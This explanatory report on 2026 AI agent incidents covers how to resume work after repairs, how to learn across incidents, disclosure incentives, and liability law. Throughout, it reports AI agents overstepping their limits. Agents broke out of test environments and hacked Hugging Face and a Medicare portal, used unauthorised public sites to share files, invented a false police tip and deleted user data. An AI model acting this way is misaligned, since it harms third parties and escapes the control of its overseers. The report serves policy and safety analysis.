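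To test whether flawed training exercises matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This supports repairing the exercises, though Anthropic had picked especially bad ones and says they can't be the only cause of its incidents.

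Anthropic also modified its new monitor before using it in training, so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

### When to start again

A few clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that it worked if the failure was rare. Suppose the failure occurred once in 1,000 runs. Even if the repair did nothing, a company would have a 74% chance of seeing no failure in 300 runs (0.999^300). It takes about 3,000 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. In general, after *n* clean runs, a company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Resampling from just before the harmful step usually needs fewer runs, because the failure is more common there.

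Companies can resume work in stages. Anthropic restarted its internal cybersecurity evaluations once the new monitoring and isolation were in place, and external ones once its partners had adopted the new practices. By the end of August it had resumed most reinforcement learning training, but some risky exercises were still awaiting manual review. After the false tip, it switched off internet access in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

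That last condition is a good one for deployers too, and they can check it by replaying the recorded incident to the monitor. If the monitor misses the incident, the agent should stay off or run without the permission that made the damage possible.

Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether it would pause comparable training and deployments until METR had finished its review. Waiting for an outside review can seriously delay work if the review takes months. But the team that needs the agent for a deadline shouldn't decide alone when to resume, since it has the strongest incentive to believe the repair worked.

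### Learning across incidents

The searches of summer 2026 began when Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and Anthropic then started the review that uncovered its own cases. If Hugging Face had repaired its servers quietly, some of these discoveries would probably have come much later.

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish this kind of investigation, which explains one event, from analysis of many incidents together, which can reveal recurring causes and might eventually allow forecasts, as in aviation and epidemiology. They warn that nobody learns anything from merely collecting reports. Their proposed template links initial, follow-up and final reports under one number, so a later finding can correct an early guess. They also want reports in a machine-readable format, so researchers can sort old cases by new categories.

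OpenAI's first six reports under its new scheme show how comparing incidents can help. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one case in which models used a software repository as a message board, and another in which agents shared files through a public hosting site although they were supposed to use only local ones. Together with the wiki and the package store in the Hugging Face case, these incidents suggest that agents tend to use any shared place where they can write. An engineer who knew of only one case would have blocked one website and missed the wider pattern.

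Counting incidents is harder. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor, treats several users' losses as one incident, but another database might list each loss separately. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether repeated failures of one model are one incident or many. Calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how many runs went well, and OpenAI warns that its six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

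#### Openness and self-incrimination

A company that reports its own incident also gives prosecutors and claimants evidence against it. Kwon agreed that the Medicare intrusion might have remained undiscovered without OpenAI's email. The Australian government then set up a taskforce that is considering, among other things, whether OpenAI committed an offence. The delay deserved criticism, but other companies might conclude that OpenAI should have said nothing.

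Suppose a company pays a penalty *F* for an incident it reports and *G* for a hidden incident that outsiders discover, which happens with probability *q*. If the company cares only about expected penalties, it will report when *F* < *qG*. With a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty for hiding an incident would have to be more than 20 times the penalty for reporting it to make the company report.

Governments can change any of the three numbers. They can punish concealment more severely, raise the chance of discovery by giving outside evaluators access to a company's logs, or reduce the penalty for those who report promptly. US aviation does the last of these. Pilots who report an inadvertent, noncriminal violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule could protect AI developers from penalties when they report promptly, but still leave them liable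 for the damage.

Victims may also prefer to keep an incident quiet. After Services Australia confirmed the intrusion, its security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. A short embargo is reasonable while a flaw is still open, but it is harder to justify once the portal is offline, because other agencies may be running similar software and need to check their own logs.

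## Legal responsibility when nobody meant harm

The Australian taskforce has to decide whether OpenAI may have committed an offence, although nobody at the company wanted its agent inside the Medicare portal. Most serious offences require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act, so criminal law is poorly suited to accidents involving agents. Injured people can bring several civil claims that do not require malice, but courts developed these for careless people and faulty products, and each has a weakness when an agent causes the harm.

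### Offences that require knowledge or intent

The homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 invented nearly fits Pennsylvania's statute on false reports. Under the statute, a person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime when he "knows he has no information" about it. But no person had that knowledge when Haiku sent the tip. Haiku is not a person in law, and Anthropic's employees learned of the tip about ten weeks later.

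The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information that way. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but only if the access itself was intentional. OpenAI's staff intentionally ran a test, but nothing published so far suggests they wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that a victim who has lost at least $5,000 can also sue under the CFAA, but has the same difficulty proving intent. The act expressly bars such suits over negligently designed software.

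If a court treated an agent's functional intent as the company's intent, the company would be guilty of a crime that none of its people had intended or known about. Functional intent only describes an agent's behaviour, while the British law firm Stewarts, in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), calls intent "a state of (human) mind". Courts may still be tempted to consider the agent's state of mind. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and a human who had written this could hardly claim to have broken in by accident.

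People who run an agent and deliberately use it to commit a crime are easy to convict, by the same reasoning that makes a smuggler guilty when he sends an unwitting courier. In an accident, nobody has that intent. The closest substitute is wilful blindness, which in US law means that someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who suspects that the company's agents are breaking into websites and tells staff not to read the logs could meet that standard, but one who never thought of looking would not.

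The law normally treats a company as knowing only what its employees know, but under some laws what the company tolerated also counts. In Pennsylvania, a company can be guilty of an offence that a senior manager "recklessly tolerated", and under Australian federal law a court can infer a company's intent from a corporate culture that tolerated lawbreaking. The Australian rule still requires that an employee, agent or officer committed the act, and a program may not count as any of these. Rules about tolerance matter most when an incident repeats. If a company left an agent running unchanged after one false tip, it would find it hard to claim that a second was unexpected.

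### One emptied flat and five kinds of claim

Suppose a property management firm buys an agent from the company that developed its model. The firm lets the agent order services and give door codes to contractors without approval. An employee asks it to have "the empty flat on Mill Street" cleared by Friday. The firm manages two flats there, and the agent picks the occupied one. A clearance crew takes the tenant's belongings to the dump, including a laptop with her only copies of her family photos. She has lost $20,000 worth of property, although the developer, the deployer (the firm) and the user (its employee) didn't mean any harm.

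| Claim | What the tenant has to prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her reasonable care and did not take it, which caused foreseeable damage |
| Employer's liability | An employee wronged her in the course of the job |
| Product liability | A product was defective when its maker supplied it, and the defect caused injury or damage to property |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity is uncommon, stays highly dangerous even when people are careful, and caused the damage |
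| Contract | The defendant made her a promise and broke it |

The tenant's most natural claim against the firm is negligence. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a phone call to confirm the address costs $2 and going to the wrong flat causes $20,000 of harm. If the agent picks the wrong flat once in 1,000 orders, the expected loss is $20 per order, and the firm should have called. If it does so only once in 20,000 orders, the expected loss is $1, so the firm was not careless and the tenant gets nothing.

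In practice, nobody may know the error rate, and agents are too new for courts to have settled what reasonable care with them involves. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which weakens the developer's defence that it could not have foreseen this particular mistake. A more serious obstacle is that American courts often refuse negligence claims from strangers who have lost only money. The tenant lost physical things, but many victims of agents do not.

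**An employer's liability** covers the employee who wrote the ambiguous request, so the firm must pay if that employee was careless. It is less clear whether the firm must also pay for the AI agent's own mistake. Dickinson Wright notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Employers therefore cannot avoid liability by claiming that the program was on a "frolic", meaning a private errand unrelated to the job, as they can with an employee.

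The law firm goes too far in concluding that if you use the tool, "you own what the tool does". If a carpenter's hammer breaks and a piece hits a passer-by, the carpenter is usually liable only if he was careless. The best-known chatbot case is consistent with this. In 2024, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for giving a customer a wrong answer. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument, but it held the airline liable because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the answer accurate.

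**Product liability** would let the tenant sue the developer even though she has had no dealings with it. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward. It is harder to say what counts as a defect. An agent that chooses correctly 999 times out of 1,000 may be a good product with a known limit. In many US states, the tenant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was available, such as an agent that asks when two addresses fit the request. A competitor's agent that does this would be strong evidence that such a design was available.

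The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, makes this claim easier. It treats software as a product even when a company supplies it over the internet. It doesn't require proof of carelessness, and if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers the tenant's belongings, and also her photos, because it includes the destruction of private data. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property and data for professional use, so a company in PocketOS's position would get nothing.

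**Strict liability** traditionally applies to activities like blasting with explosives. Ordering a flat clearance is nothing like that, but running hundreds of skilled hacking agents with their safety filters off is closer. A better model may be the old rule, found in many places, that an owner who knew a dog was inclined to bite must pay for a bite without further proof of fault. A developer whose own tests show that its model breaks into computers has comparable knowledge. However, courts would have to extend the rule from animals to software, and most would probably leave that to legislators.

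The tenant has no **contract** claim against the developer, because neither has promised the other anything. She may have a claim against her landlord under the lease. The firm probably owes the clearance company its fee. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a binding contract even if no human reviews it.

### Terms that pass the loss to the customer

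Contracts matter more between the developer and the firm. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Such a clause cannot take away the tenant's claims, because she never agreed to it, but it can determine who bears the loss. If the terms also require the firm to reimburse the developer, the firm would pay even if the tenant won against the developer. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. A fine or prison sentence is much harder to pass on to someone else than a debt.

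Providers have a reasonable argument for some version of these terms. The developer can't know that a customer has let its agent hand out door codes, and if it paid for every loss, careful customers would subsidise careless ones through higher prices. But the customer can't retrain a model that guesses when it should ask. It is fair to make customers responsible for the permissions and instructions they give an agent, but a clause that makes them responsible for every mistake gives the developer less reason to fix faults that only it can fix.

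### What insurers will pay for

A firm left with the loss will turn to its insurer. According to Stewarts, coverage may be very different depending on whether the firm was the victim or ran the agent.

A victim is in a fairly good position to claim on its cyber insurance. Policies typically cover unauthorised access, malicious code and similar events regardless of who or what caused them, and few insurers have yet excluded attacks by AI. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore claim for the cost of responding to the incident and restoring data, and for losses from interrupted business.

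The operator's own cyber policy will not automatically cover harm to others. Professional liability insurance generally requires that someone allege a wrongful act by the operator, such as a failure to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. Showing that an agent has "gone rogue" is unlikely to be enough. Many policies also exclude intentional acts, and an insurer might try to attribute the agent's apparently deliberate attack to the company. Stewarts thinks policyholders should resist this, because nobody at the company intended the attack.

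If an operator's insurance policy covers only wrongful acts, insisting that there was no human error may undermine its insurance claim. This is tolerable under negligence law, because an operator that made no error usually owes nothing. Under strict liability, however, it could owe the full damages and have no coverage. Legislators who want strict liability to compensate victims would need to check that insurers will cover it, or a small operator may go bankrupt.

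How an insurer counts events can matter as much as who was at fault. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per event after the policyholder has paid the first $50,000, and an agent causes 100 losses of $40,000 each. If the losses count as one event, they total $4 million and the insurer pays the full $1 million. If they count as 100 events, each falls below $50,000 and the insurer pays nothing. Stewarts also sees insurers starting to add blanket AI exclusions to general liability policies. A broadly worded exclusion could apply even when an agent played only a minor part in the loss.

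### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), rather than Hugging Face or its insurer, brought the first test of these rules in the Hugging Face case. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint, which accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" and without permission accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing them "to be accessed", an offence under California's computer crime law.

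LASST also relies on a California law in force since January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law removes a defense, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The complaint cites agents that described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", but this does not show what OpenAI's staff knew. The warnings that staff received in May and June are more relevant, though they may show only that OpenAI knew its agents could escape, not that it knew they would enter Hugging Face.

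LASST also has to show that it was injured itself. It says its staff took dozens of hours away from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the claim has some chance, but it is an awkward way to litigate a break-in at another company. LASST's founder said he acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. The suit seeks court orders rather than damages. OpenAI calls it "completely without merit".

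California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on November 16 that depends less on whether anyone knew about the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

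International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking court orders, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. The penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, but about $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded. No court had ruled on the state's claims when the suit became public, and OpenAI was still contesting LASST's suit in November.

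### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap in the CFAA that makes such lawsuits difficult. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its two main rules:

- An operator would be liable if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
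- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

Neither rule requires that a human intended the break-in. However, MeriTalk's wording of the first rule attributes the recklessness to the agent. Read literally, this could make a criminal of a scientist who asks for a calculation and whose agent, without his knowledge, exploits a flaw in a university's server. Hawley's own description is narrower. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which attributes the recklessness to the user, whose conduct criminal law can judge. The final text should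 state clearly that the user must have been reckless.

The second rule is close to negligence, which is an unusually low standard for a crime that, according to Murphy, could send the heads of AI companies to prison. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing its models for hacking skills. The "had reason to know" wording has the clear advantage of removing most of the incentive not to test. Leading developers test for these skills routinely, so a dispute involving one of them would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

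Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal in November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act is a different bill. Hawley also has an older proposal with Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Hawley's office. The AI LEAD Act could help the tenant on Mill Street, but Hawley's newer bill would not, because nobody hacked anything.

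### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way to divide responsibility that does not depend on the type of harm. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes his paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which sorts the human choices behind an AI system into five layers. If the agent had also once sent a crew to the wrong garage, the choices behind the emptied flat might look like this:

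| Layer | Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | To reward the model for finishing tasks | Developer |
| Training and alignment | To include few exercises where asking is the right answer | Developer |
| Deployment | To let the agent release door codes without approval | Firm |
| User's instructions | To write "the empty flat" without a number | Employee |
| Ongoing care | To change nothing after the mistake with the garage | Firm, and the developer if it knew |

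At each layer, Hilbert asks whose decision was involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how responsibility should be divided. He does not claim that the answers give exact percentages of responsibility. The framework mainly helps keep an inquiry from stopping at the last person who worked with the agent, in this case an employee who left out a number.

Hilbert also identifies four gaps in enforcement. Several companies may have contributed to one harm, outsiders can't see the evidence, systems change after their release, and courts are slow. To deal with shared harm, he draws on the US Superfund law on toxic waste, under which one polluter may have to pay for a whole clean-up if nobody can separate the polluters' contributions. Under a similar rule, the tenant could collect the full amount from the developer if the firm went bankrupt. To deal with hidden evidence, he proposes that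 when foreseeable harm occurs, the company should have to show that it took adequate care. This would help the tenant a great deal, because only the developer has the test results. It would also favour companies that keep good records, which seems fair.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias doubted in 2004 that such a search through human choices would always find someone responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, he argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can sufficiently predict and control what it does. A machine that learns changes the rules it acts by, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator has that control. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. Most current language models don't learn in this sense while they work, but their makers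 can't reliably predict their actions either, so his argument still applies.

Hilbert argues that every AI "starts with goals that a human defines" and that a chain of deliberate human choices follows. Ayres and Balkin similarly argue that somebody chose to run the risk. They are right that human choices caused the harm, but those choices may all have been reasonable. Nobody was at fault if the agent picks the wrong flat only once in 20,000 orders, the developer trained it well, the firm checked its record, and the employee wrote an instruction that any colleague would have understood.

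Matthias therefore seems right that there will sometimes be nobody to blame. The same is true of many accidents without AI, and the law can still decide who pays. The firm gains from the 19,999 orders that go well, so it is reasonable to ask it to cover the loss from the one that doesn't, as it covers its other running costs. In the incidents so far, the gap in responsibility has also been much smaller than the phrase "rogue AI" suggests, because somebody could have blocked the police form, narrowed the PocketOS token or acted on the warnings at OpenAI.

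### Strict liability and disclosure

Strict liability would make the firm pay in such a case. It would also give operators a reason to ask whether a job needs an agent at all, because they would have to count every accident as a cost. Under negligence law, an operator that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no such reason. However, strict liability would also discourage companies from admitting accidents.

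This effect can be strong. Without damages, a company reports an incident if *F* < *qG*, where *q* is the chance of discovery and *F* and *G* are the two penalties from the earlier calculation. Damages *L* are due whenever the incident becomes known, whether or not the company reported it, so the company reports only if *F* + *L* < *q*(*G* + *L*), or *F* < *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*. With a 5% chance of discovery, each $100,000 in damages adds $95,000 to the expected gain from staying silent. Under negligence law, a company that was careful owes no damages, so they don't discourage it from reporting.

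The effect disappears when victims will notice anyway, because *q* is then close to 1. Hugging Face found its intruders without OpenAI's help, but Services Australia and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure did not find theirs on their own. Strict liability would discourage disclosure most in cases like these, where outsiders depend on it.

Negligence law, by contrast, gives careful companies no reason to hide an incident, but it makes explaining what went wrong expensive for careless ones, because claimants need proof of carelessness and an explanation can provide it. Much of LASST's account comes from the technical report that OpenAI published about its own failures, and other developers' lawyers will have noticed that such a report can be used against the company that publishes it. Under strict liability, claimants don't need proof of carelessness, so once an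 incident is public, a frank explanation costs the company less.

A Senate hearing on September 30 covered both liability and transparency. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Senator Hawley wanted AI companies to face the same liability as other manufacturers, while METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

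Aviation law suggests one way to have both. US law bars parties to a damages suit from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, but victims can still sue the airline and prove their case with other evidence. A similar rule could keep what AI companies tell an official investigator about causes out of damages suits, and a separate penalty for concealment could give them a reason to come forward. The protection should not cover the basic facts a victim needs to bring a claim, such as the fact that an agent emptied the tenant's flat.
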